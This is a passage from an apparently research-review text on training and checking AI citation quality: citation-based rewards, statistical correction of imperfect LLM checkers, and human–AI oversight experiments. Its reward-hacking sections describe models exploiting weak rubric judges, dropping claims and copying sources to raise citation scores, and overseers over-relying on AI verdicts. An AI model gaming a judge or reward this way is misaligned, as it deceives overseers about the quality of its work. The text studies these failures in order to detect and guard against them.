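Human raters confirmed the gains, although the 90% margins of error were 6 to 8 points. The evidence is more independent for the explanations, because those raters had not supplied any of the training labels, while the raters for the factual questions came from the same pool as the people who supplied the labels.

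Choosing from too many candidates also seemed to make answers worse. On the explanations, people found the reinforcement-learning model's answers less plausible as the number of candidates grew, even though having more candidates can only raise the expected reward.

GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" when its best answer scored below a threshold. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, the share of good answers rose above 90% for the factual questions and above 80% for the explanations. Answering fewer questions is reasonable here because the researchers reported how many the system skipped.

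Even a reward based on human judgments of support doesn't ensure truth. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to prompt false answers, people rated 59.3% of GopherCite's answers as supported and plausible but only 22.2% as truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

### Rewards for single sentences and citations

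Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, used an entailment model and ALCE's scoring rules instead of a reward learned from human preferences. Their model, a seven-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, first learned to cite by imitating ChatGPT. It then gained or lost 0.2 points for each of the following:

- an expected fact, depending on whether the answer included it
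- a sentence, depending on whether its cited passages entailed it
- a citation, depending on whether it was relevant under ALCE's rule

Each citation reward applied to one sentence or citation, so training could treat good and bad sentences in the same answer differently. On questions asking for explanations, this produced a citation precision of 60.2%, compared with 50.6% when each answer received only a total score.

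The researchers tried reinforcement learning and *rejection sampling*, in which the model writes several continuations, a program keeps those with the highest reward, and the model trains on the result. These are the scores for the explanations:

| Training | Citation recall | Citation precision | Expected facts included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating ChatGPT only | 49.7% | 45.7% | 12.0% |
| Then reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 51.1% | 11.6% |
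| Then rejection sampling | 58.8% | 55.0% | 11.7% |
| Then both | 60.9% | 60.2% | 11.5% |

All of these scores are automatic, and no human evaluation confirmed the gains. In rejection sampling, the T5 checker from *TRUE* supplied both the citation rewards and the final citation scores. In reinforcement learning, a smaller AttrScore model supplied the rewards and the T5 checker only scored the results, so this is a partial test of whether the gains hold under a different checker. Reinforcement learning raised recall by 1.6 points and precision by 5.4, compared with 9.1 and 9.3 for rejection sampling. The change of checker may not explain the smaller gains, because the training methods also differ.

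There is some evidence that the model learned to copy and to say less, as in the invented example. Huang and colleagues read 30 answers from the final model to classify its citation errors and noticed that its writing had become more extractive, meaning closer to the sources' wording. Most of the errors were still misreadings of the cited passages.

The model's AutoAIS score rose from 51.3% to 66.1% on ExpertQA questions, which it had not trained on, while the total number of sentences in its answers fell by 14%. A separate automatic measure of factual accuracy barely changed. The drop in length alone doesn't show that quality fell, since shorter answers can be better. But in another test, the researchers removed the reward for expected facts and trained only on citation quality. Recall of correct answers then fell from 17.5% to 12.6% on questions that ask for a list, and the citation scores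 did not improve.

### Citation rubrics as rewards

A *rubric* is a list of criteria that a judge checks one at a time. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, used citation rubrics to train agents on questions that take several searches to answer. If the reward depends only on the final answer, an agent that guesses correctly gets the same reward as one that finds all the evidence.

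Their program splits each question into single facts. For "Where was the founder of Acme born?", the facts would be that a certain person founded Acme and that this person was born in a certain town. A fact counts if it meets three conditions:

1. The agent's response names the person and any other missing details.
2. The cited pages fully support the fact, according to the judge, DeepSeek-V3.2.
3. A chain of supported facts connects it to the final answer.

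Let *c* be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let *r* be the share of facts that count, divided by the highest share among the agent's attempts at the same question. The reward is 0.7*c* + 0.3*cr*, so good citations add nothing if the answer is wrong. The program reads at most 20 cited pages, so that agents can't raise their reward by citing a huge number of them. But it checks each fact against all of these pages together, so a fact cited to the wrong page still counts if another cited page supports it.

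With the longer of two text limits, the larger agent scored 5 to 7 percentage points higher on four benchmarks than an agent rewarded only for correct answers. The benchmarks have known answers, so this gain doesn't depend on the judge's opinion of the citations. It also doesn't show that people would accept more of the citations.

Small choices in a rubric matter more when a model trains on it. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which also concerns training research agents, includes a prompt for citation precision that accepts a snippet if it supports "some key points" of the claim. Used as a reward, this would give partial support the same score as full support. Another prompt gives zero to factual claims that need a citation but lack one. This discourages a model from dropping citations, but the model can still avoid the penalty by leaving out the claims.

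Adding up scores across criteria creates another loophole. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that a model can miss a critical criterion and recover the points on easier ones. An answer with nine trivial, well-cited sentences and one that gives an unsupported drug dose would still have 90% of its sentences supported.

### Weak and strong judges

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without achieving what it was supposed to measure. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied it in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using rubrics for medical and scientific answers. The judge decided whether a text contained what a criterion required, which is similar to checking whether a source supports a claim, although the rubrics did not test citations.

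The researchers trained copies of a seven-billion-parameter model with either a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers but had no influence on training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

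| Training judge | Medical answers | Scientific answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on medical answers.

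The rising percentages may overstate the problem. Once a model stops improving, a larger share of newly accepted criteria will be the judge's random mistakes, even if the model isn't exploiting the judge. But the model trained with GPT-4o-mini also declined on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians and GPT-4.1 as the grader. It peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B stayed near its peak.

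The two training judges had scored much closer together on ordinary answers. Against labels from medical experts, GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B had 80.2. In science, the scores were 74.5 and 80.1. A developer could easily have accepted this gap to get a cheaper judge.

The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, so they were hardly closer to the experts than GPT-OSS-120B was. If the panel shared some of that model's mistakes, the comparison would underestimate reward hacking with the stronger judge. The researchers also ran each training configuration only once, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

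Across all runs, there were 53,447 cases in which the training judge newly accepted a criterion that the whole panel rejected. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer left unstated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a matching topic. These proportions barely changed during training or between judges, so training mostly produced more of the same errors. Citation checkers make similar mistakes.

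A better judge also doesn't make up for what a rubric leaves out. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three models preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the original on 78.4% of prompts and found the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including certain content, and only 9% depended on checking that content's truth or avoiding something unwanted.

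This reversal may be so large partly because the prompt without the rubric told the judges to rate a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. Still, these rubrics encouraged the model to say more, which is the opposite of what a strict citation checker would do.

Similar problems occur with other automatic scores. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on a learned reward beyond a certain point lowered the score from a more trusted reward model. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports near-perfect automatic scores for a system tuned to its judge, whereas human assessors gave the best submission to the 2025 TREC RAG track only 0.84 for support.

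### Evidence of real improvement

The most direct test is to have people label citations from the model before and after training, without knowing which version wrote them. These labels must not be used in training. The trained model's output needs its own labels because the checker's error rates on earlier output may no longer apply.

A second checker is cheaper and can run throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge every 20 steps with a stronger judge from another model family, using prompts unlike those in training. A growing gap between their scores suggests that the model is learning what the training judge scores highly. The second judge may share some of the same weaknesses, so people still need to check a sample. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid this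 problem in controlled experiments by planting known biases in a judge, so they can identify when a model starts to exploit those biases.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This gap should shrink as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In every main run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while the training judge's score kept rising until at or near the end of the run. The measure could help a developer decide when to stop training, but it doesn't identify wrong verdicts.

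None of these tests is enough if answers become less informative. In the invented example, human labels would correctly show support rising from 93.5% to 100%, but the number of supported sentences would fall from about 94 to 60. Evaluators therefore also need to measure how many relevant, supported facts an answer contains, how much of its wording is copied, and how many questions the model declines to answer.

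## Statistical results: what an imperfect checker can establish

An overseer can use a checker to estimate how many of a system's citations are bad, or to identify the bad ones. If the overseer knows the checker's error rates, they can use them to correct the count, but they can't tell which individual verdicts are wrong.

### Correcting a flag rate

Let *b* be the true share of bad citations. If a checker flags a share *c* of the bad citations and a share *f* of the good ones, its overall flag rate is

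*F* = *cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)

and solving for *b* gives

*b* = (*F* − *f*) ÷ (*c* − *f*)

The Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978, estimates how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. Agnoli and colleagues applied a version of it to AI Overviews. For a language-model judge, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's two error rates from examples that both people and the judge have labelled.

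Goo and colleagues measured these rates for five checkers on 208 SciFact claims, 71 of them unsupported:

| Checker | Good citations passed | Bad citations flagged | *c* − *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore, 3 billion parameters | 90% | 54% | 0.44 |
| OpenScholar's own checker | 50% | 92% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% | 0.38 |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% | 0.26 |
| DeBERTa | 25% | 97% | 0.22 |

The checkers differ mainly in how strict they are. AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa also give scores, which separate supported from unsupported claims about equally well. Each has an 87 to 90% chance of scoring a random supported claim above a random unsupported one. AttrScore's rates are slightly inflated because the researchers used these same claims to choose its prompt. On 802 other claims, it passed 94% of the supported ones and flagged 48% of the unsupported ones.

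Suppose the most lenient and the strictest of these checkers each judge 1,000 citations, of which 100 are bad:

| | AttrScore | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Good citations flagged, of 900 | 90 | 675 |
| Bad citations flagged, of 100 | 54 | 97 |
| All flags | 144 | 772 |
| Flags that are right | 38% | 13% |
| Corrected share of bad citations | (0.144 − 0.10) ÷ 0.44 = 10% | (0.772 − 0.75) ÷ 0.22 = 10% |

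AttrScore flags 14% of the batch and DeBERTa flags 77%, but both rates become 10% after correction for the checkers' errors. The correction doesn't help anyone find the bad citations. A person who read everything AttrScore flagged would still miss 46 bad citations, and a person who read everything DeBERTa flagged would have to read most of the batch.

The correction is also sensitive to errors in the measured rates when *c* − *f* is small, because it divides those errors by that difference. If DeBERTa's false rejection rate were 73% instead of 75%, the corrected estimate from the same 772 flags would be 17.5%, and if the rate were 77%, the estimate would be 1%. The 137 supported SciFact claims determine this rate only to within about 7 points either way. For AttrScore, changing the false rejection rate by two points in either direction gives estimates between about 6% and 14%.

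*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same formula in reverse to adjust a pass mark. If an overseer will accept at most 5% bad citations, AttrScore should flag at most 12.2% of citations (0.10 + 0.44 × 0.05), before any allowance for sampling error.

### Error rates on new material

The correction works only if the checker makes errors at the same rates on the new citations as on the data used to measure those rates. DeBERTa's error rates differed in the audit by Goo and colleagues, where it flagged about 14 to 18% of citations instead of the at least 75% implied by its rates on SciFact. AttrScore also flagged fewer citations than expected, but by a smaller margin, with 3 to 4% instead of at least 10%.

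The likely reason is that the new citations were easier to accept. SciFact's annotators wrote their claims without seeing the abstract, whereas a research system has the passages in its input when it writes and often reuses their wording.

A checker's error rates can also differ between two systems that answer the same questions. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had a judge, Gemma 4 31B, mark two smaller models' answers to exam questions. In mathematics, *c* − *f* was 0.64 for one model's answers and 0.67 for the other's, but in biology it was 0.18 and 0.53. When Fiedler applied the judge's error rates on one model's answers to both models, a biology comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. In simulations with a large enough difference between the two models, the shared correction was worse than no correction.

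Reusing error rates across systems is therefore safe only if the checker's verdict depends on whether a citation is good and not on which system produced it. Testing this requires hand-labeling citations from every system, which is much of the labeling work that reuse was meant to avoid, at least until someone has established that the rates are stable.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* combines many of the checker's verdicts with a few hand labels from the same batch, so it doesn't rely on error rates measured on other data. It estimates the share of bad citations in the batch by taking the share in the hand-labelled sample, adding the checker's flag rate in the rest of the batch, and subtracting its flag rate in the sample.

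Suppose a checker flags 16% of 10,000 citations. An assessor labels another 200, chosen at random, and finds that 22 are bad, so the hand labels alone give an estimate of 11%. The checker flags 34 of these 200 (17%), and 18 of those flags are correct. Because the checker flags a larger share of the sample than of the 10,000, the sample may contain slightly more bad citations than average. The method subtracts this one-point difference, which lowers the estimate to 10%.

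That adjustment is too large, since only about half of the flags are right. A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies it by a number chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible, which is about 0.5 here. The Rogan–Gladen correction is also possible, with error rates taken from the same 200 labels:

| Method | Estimated share of bad citations | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | 11.0% | ±4.3 points |
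| Rogan–Gladen correction | 9.6% | ±5.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.0% | ±4.4 points |
| Tuned version | 10.5% | ±3.5 points |

Only the tuned version clearly beats the hand labels alone, and it is about as precise as 310 of them.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this order of the last three methods holds in general for large samples, unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. With hand labels for a tenth of the votes, the tuned version's 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 27 to 30 points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them nearly useless.

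All of these methods require hand labels on a random sample. They also treat those labels as correct, so any mistakes the assessors make carry over into the estimate.

### ARES

Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, built prediction-powered inference into a tool for evaluating systems that answer from retrieved documents. The tool generates synthetic questions and answers from a document collection, trains a small judge on them, and corrects the judge's scores with about 150 to 300 hand labels. They tested it on two of the datasets from the original AIS study, with 200 hand labels for each:

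| | Replies in a conversation | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were right | 62.5% | 84.0% |
| Supported, according to ARES | 47.8% | 83.5% |
| Supported, according to people | 45.8% | 85.9% |

On the conversations, the judge was wrong about more than a third of the replies, yet the estimated support rate was only two points off. This shows that a checker's accuracy on single items is a poor guide to the quality of a corrected total. It is weaker evidence that the judge helped, because an estimate from 200 hand labels alone could easily have done as well, with a standard error of about 3.5 points for the replies and 2.5 for the summaries.

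Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report that ARES needed 78% fewer labels to rank nine systems, because it used 300 labels in total instead of 150 for each system. But they tested relevance instead of support, and they made the nine "systems" by mixing good and bad examples from one pool in different proportions. The judge's errors should therefore have been similar for all nine. Fiedler's biology results show that a judge's errors can differ between real systems.

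The judges also failed to generalise to very different material. A judge trained on English questions ranked systems poorly in other languages (a Kendall's tau of 0.33) and on computer code (0.28).

### How many hand labels a checker can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge can reduce the number of hand labels needed by at most a share *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. This limit holds even with the best method and unlimited verdicts. In the batch of 1,000 citations, it is 14% for AttrScore and between 2 and 3% for DeBERTa.

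Their main theorem covers judges that agree with people at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. For these judges, *ρ*² is at most one half, so they can save no more than half of the labels.

For citations, the success rate is the share of citations that are good. A checker that passes every citation would agree with people at the same rate. Compared with that checker, each correct flag adds one agreement and each wrong flag removes one, so the theorem applies when at least half of a checker's flags are wrong.

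A short calculation shows where the limit comes from. If *π* is the share of flags that are right, then

*ρ*² = (*π* − *b*)/(1 − *b*) × (*c* − *F*)/(1 − *F*)

For any checker that does better than chance, the first fraction is at most *π* and the second is at most 1. If at most half of the flags are correct, *ρ*² can't exceed one half.

This limit can apply even to strong checkers when bad citations are rare. On RAGTruth, only about a third of GauntletScore's flags were right. A more accurate checker can exceed the limit. If it gives half as many wrong verdicts as there are bad citations, the limit rises from half of the labels to three quarters.

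The theorem assumes yes-or-no verdicts, a random sample of hand labels, and a method that gives the right answer on average without modelling which items are hard. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for prediction-powered inference with graded scores. In their tests on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, the savings in hand labels from yes-or-no verdicts exceeded the limit only when leading models judged a much weaker one, and were often well below half.

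These results apply to estimating an average. A checker that saves few labels may still help decide which citations a person should read first.

### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Developers sometimes want to stop collecting human labels altogether. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test for whether this is justified. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the procedure then has four steps:

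1. Set aside one person. For each item, compare how well that person and the model agree with the remaining people.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the cost of human work. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
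4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for multiple tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that over 100 items, the model agrees better with the other annotators on 12, the person on 20, and they tie on 68. Counting ties for both, the shares are 80% for the model and 88% for the person. The model wins this comparison with the allowance for experts (*p* is about 0.02 before the correction), but not with the allowance for crowd workers. The same labels can therefore justify replacing an expert but not a crowd worker, because the test accepts a larger loss of quality when human labels cost more.

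Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. In SummEval, the dataset closest to citation checking, three experts rated summaries on four qualities, including consistency with the source. Most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency. No model passed on SummEval as a whole without worked examples in its prompt, but two passed when given four.

The test requires the same people to label many of the same items, which large projects often can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human labels each, replaces one label per item with the model's, and measures how agreement changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth, so if Krippendorff's alpha is 0.70 among people, it may fall to 0.67 with the model included. The model passes if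 it stays within this margin in at least about 95% of the draws.

The eighteen models passed in 35% of 201 model-dataset combinations, or 47% when each model used its best prompt. Success depended mainly on the dataset, so a model's pass on one task is little evidence that it will pass on another.

Both tests use agreement among people as the standard. In the AIS study, trained annotators consistently accepted vague citations that the researchers rejected, so a model that followed the written rule more closely than they did could fail the tests. The tests also need several labels per item, and most TREC assessments provide only one.

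### A guarantee on the share of bad citations caught

None of these methods limits how many bad citations slip through. Goo and colleagues did this with *split conformal prediction*, which turns a checker's scores into a flagging rule with a guaranteed catch rate. The rule works as follows:

1. Collect *n* citations that people have labelled as bad, and sort the checker's support scores for them from lowest to highest.
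2. Choose a target catch rate, such as 90%. Multiply it by *n* + 1 and round up to get *k*.
3. Use the *k*th lowest score as the threshold, and flag every new citation that scores at or below it.

With 99 bad citations and a target of 90%, *k* is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If a new bad citation comes from the same source as those 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100. The rule flags it if its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. Tied scores can only raise that probability.

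The argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. It doesn't require the checker to be accurate or its scores to follow any particular distribution. Even a checker with random scores would satisfy the guarantee, but it would also flag about 90% of the good citations. A more accurate checker can satisfy the guarantee while flagging fewer good citations, which reduces the work of reviewing them.

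The extra 1 in the formula matters in small samples. With 25 bad citations, *k* is 24 and the expected catch rate is 24/26, or 92.3%. In repeated tests, Goo and colleagues measured 92.2%, compared with 84.8% for a threshold set at the ordinary 90th percentile. The guarantee is an average over possible samples, so the true catch rate of any one threshold can be higher or lower. With 99 scores, it has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%.

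The researchers set their thresholds with AttrScore's scores on QASA, a set of questions about research papers. The bad citations were passages from the right paper that didn't answer the question. They then applied the same thresholds to the 71 unsupported SciFact claims:

| Target catch rate | Caught on QASA | Caught on SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 94% | 94% | 44% |
| 98% | 98% | 61% |

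The guarantee held on matched data but failed on SciFact, where the exchangeability assumption did not hold. The QASA passages were easy to reject, with an average support score of 0.20. The SciFact passages were on the same topic as the claims and scored 0.50 on average, and many therefore exceeded the threshold. Goo and colleagues consider the SciFact examples harder than most real citation errors, which would put the catch rate in practice between the rates in the two columns.

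Setting the threshold on the SciFact errors restored the 90% catch rate, but the checker then flagged about 46% of the citations from deployed systems. With the QASA threshold, it had flagged about 3% of citations from OpenScholar and 6% from PaperQA2.

Goo and colleagues recommend setting a new threshold for each system by labelling at least 200 of its flagged citations. But bad citations that the checker flags have lower scores than those it misses, so a threshold based only on flagged citations would be too low. The labels need to come from a random sample of all citations. If 10% are bad, finding 99 bad ones takes about 990 labels, or roughly 50 hours at three minutes each.

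## Experiments in which people and checkers share the work

Few overseers can read every citation, but they can divide the work with an automated checker in several ways, and different errors go unnoticed in each. Suppose a checker judges 1,000 citations, 100 of them bad. It passes 40 of the bad ones and flags 50 of the good ones. Its confidence is low for 150 citations, including 25 of the bad ones it passed and 35 of the good ones it flagged.

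| Arrangement | Citations a person reads | Bad citations accepted | Good citations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker decides alone | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| A person reviews only the flags | 110 | 40 | 0 |
| A person reviews only the uncertain cases | 150 | 15 | 15 |
| A person decides every case with the verdict in view | 1,000 | 20 | 25 |

The second and third rows assume that the person makes no mistakes. The last row assumes that the person repeats half of the checker's errors and makes no others.

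Someone who reads only the flags never sees a false acceptance. A stricter threshold, such as the conformal one from Goo and colleagues, reduces false acceptances but gives the person more to read. Someone who reads only uncertain cases misses the checker's confident errors of both kinds. In the last arrangement the person sees every citation, so an error remains only if the person agrees with it. Yet in this example, reading all 1,000 citations leaves more errors than reading 150. Whether that happens in practice depends on how well the checker's confidence identifies its mistakes and how often people follow the checker when it is wrong.

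### Sending uncertain cases to people

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement at Google DeepMind. Raters used web searches to decide whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users were accurate. The sentences came without sources, so the task was fact-checking rather than citation checking. The researchers treated the majority verdict of three people trained in fact-checking as correct.

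The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, fine-tuned to split a sentence into claims, search for evidence, copy out quotes, and give its reasoning and a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining outputs that agreed with that verdict. The human raters were 475 people recruited through the website Prolific, who had no special skill in fact-checking.

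The AI rater judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people. Taking the majority verdict of several people raised human accuracy to 80.6% (84.7% in the paper's appendix). But people did better than the AI rater on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower (71.3% against 60.5%). Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when people could also see the AI rater's search results and quotes.

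These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gains. Based on the published percentages, the AI rater made about 236 errors, and only about 111 of them were among the 280 uncertain sentences that people reviewed. No one read the other 125, so even perfect reviewers would have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. At the 91.3% accuracy reached, those 125 made up about three quarters of the remaining errors.

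Routing helped little or not at all in later studies of other tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, combined GPT-5-mini with human raters on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. Routing added 0.4 percentage points, too little for their study to detect reliably. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

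Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found a larger potential gain from combining people with a model, but did not achieve it. Across eight datasets, Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time and a majority of three people 62.5%. Choosing whichever was right on each item would have given 78.0%. But the best rule for routing items between the model and people in each of 260 set-ups averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two working alone. An overseer therefore needs to test a checker's confidence on the relevant material before using it to decide what people read.

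Some of the peer reviewers interviewed by Fang and colleagues preferred to leave background citations to AI and personally check those that a paper's main argument depends on. This may make unseen errors less harmful, though it doesn't make them rarer.

### Showing people the verdict, the reasons or the evidence

Jain and colleagues also gave separate groups different parts of the AI rater's output. These are individual accuracies on the 280 uncertain sentences, with the last figure calculated from the others:

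| What people saw | All sentences | AI rater right | AI rater wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Showing people the AI rater's reasoning and verdicts helped most when the AI was right and did serious harm when it was wrong. The researchers call this harm *over-reliance*, which means doing worse with wrong advice than with none. Search results and quotes caused no detectable over-reliance. Showing another group two outputs supporting opposite verdicts avoided over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy. Offering human raters double pay for accurate work didn't stop them from following wrong verdicts, and every form of help slowed them down.

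The benefit of showing quotes disappeared as the raters gained practice. In a later round, people without help judged 74.1% of the uncertain sentences correctly, and quotes did not significantly improve their accuracy. Seeing the full output, including the AI rater's confidence, lowered it to 70.0%. Routing still worked, with an overall accuracy of 90.3% without quotes and 90.5% with them. Some of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may therefore have come from practice, since people from previous rounds could take part in the group that saw quotes.

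An earlier experiment found the same danger in fluent explanations. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify, half of them false. Explanations from GPT-3.5 and passages from Wikipedia led to almost the same overall accuracy (74% and 73%, against 59% with no help). Reading an explanation took one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. But GPT-3.5 reached the wrong answer on 22% of the claims, and the results for those claims were very different:

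| What people saw | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| An explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and an explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who saw a wrong explanation did worse than chance. Adding the passages didn't significantly help, even though people spent time reading them.

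A more accurate checker would raise overall accuracy but would not solve this problem. If its explanations were right 95% of the time and people responded as they did here, people given explanations would be right about 84% of the time, compared with 78% for people given passages. Those given explanations would still do worse than the checker alone and would catch only about a third of its errors.

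Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, came closer to citation checking. They gave 162 people answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation, and asked whether each answer matched its article. By design, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw only a language model's explanation. The error rates below follow from the published averages:

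| Help | Time per answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 19% | 16% |
| Explanation | 25.4 seconds | 60% | 2% |

People spent 20 seconds less per answer with explanations than with the full article, but missed more than twice as many errors. With the paragraphs, they spent 13 seconds less and didn't miss more errors, though they rejected more correct answers. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, so a developer who measured only accuracy and time would probably have chosen the explanations.

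This test put explanations at a disadvantage because the prompt told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. A checker with a neutral prompt would dispute answers more often. The result is better evidence of what happens when a checker justifies a wrong answer than of how often people would miss errors with a good checker.

People may also read less of the evidence when they have an explanation. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw claims with an AI verdict and two documents they could open with a click. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Of the people who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55 to 57% of those who saw one. However, people accepted the wrong verdicts 36% of the time, with no significant difference between the groups. Easy access to the documents may have limited the harm.

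In *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that linked claims to their evidence lowered people's trust in the language model but had no significant effect on how much they relied on it, which suggests that distrust alone doesn't change what people do. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people used an automatic check on 58% of the claims they investigated, but named it the most helpful tool for only 23% of their verdicts.

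Shi and colleagues measured how often people corrected Sonnet's errors. Without help, a majority of people gave the right answer on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. This fell to 20.6% when people saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with reasons, even though the researchers hid the ranking and the model's confidence. The researchers don't treat this as proof that seeing the answers caused the drop, but it is consistent with the TREC result, where assessors who could see GPT-4o's label agreed with it much more often.

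### Time pressure, rare errors and more capable authors

These experiments mostly gave people enough time. Si and colleagues set no limit, Warren and colleagues allowed five minutes per claim, and Jain and colleagues told raters to put quality before quantity. Someone with a hundred citations to check before a deadline might depend more on a checker's quick verdict. Fang and colleagues found that lack of time already leads peer reviewers to check citations selectively.

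Errors were also common in these experiments, making up 30% of the answers in one and half of the claims or verdicts in others. When errors are rare, most rejections are wrong even if people check carefully. If 2% of the answers were wrong and people given paragraphs made mistakes at the rates Irons and colleagues found, only about one rejection in eleven would be correct. People might also become less attentive after a long run of good citations, which none of these experiments tested.

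The experiments also did not test claims from writers who know much more than the reviewer. Most participants were members of the public, and they could usually understand the material. A more capable system could write a claim whose flaw only a specialist would notice, or cite a passage that looks conclusive until someone reads the rest of the page. Showing reviewers evidence without a verdict would then offer less protection, especially if the same system had selected the evidence. Shi and colleagues say their results don't establish what happens with systems beyond human ability. They suggest that such systems may need to supply evidence or tests that people can check even if they couldn't have produced the answer themselves.

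### The dispute over replacing assessors

The published dispute is mainly about relevance judgments, in which an assessor decides whether a document is useful for a search. Evaluations such as TREC use these judgments to compare search engines.

The case for replacing human assessors with a model is strongest when the model is compared with the assessors available, not with an ideal reader. A carefully designed program could well be better than a person who doesn't read the source. At three minutes each, a thousand citations take a person 50 hours to check, while a cheap decision model can check a thousand claims for a few cents. A program doesn't get tired, and another researcher can run it again with the same instructions. Human assessors also read carelessly. Those in the TREC study overlooked statements in the middle of a passage. In *GhostCite* (2026), 77% of 30 surveyed reviewers said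 they didn't check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. Fang and colleagues examined the reviewing guidelines of six conferences and found an instruction to look up citations in only one.

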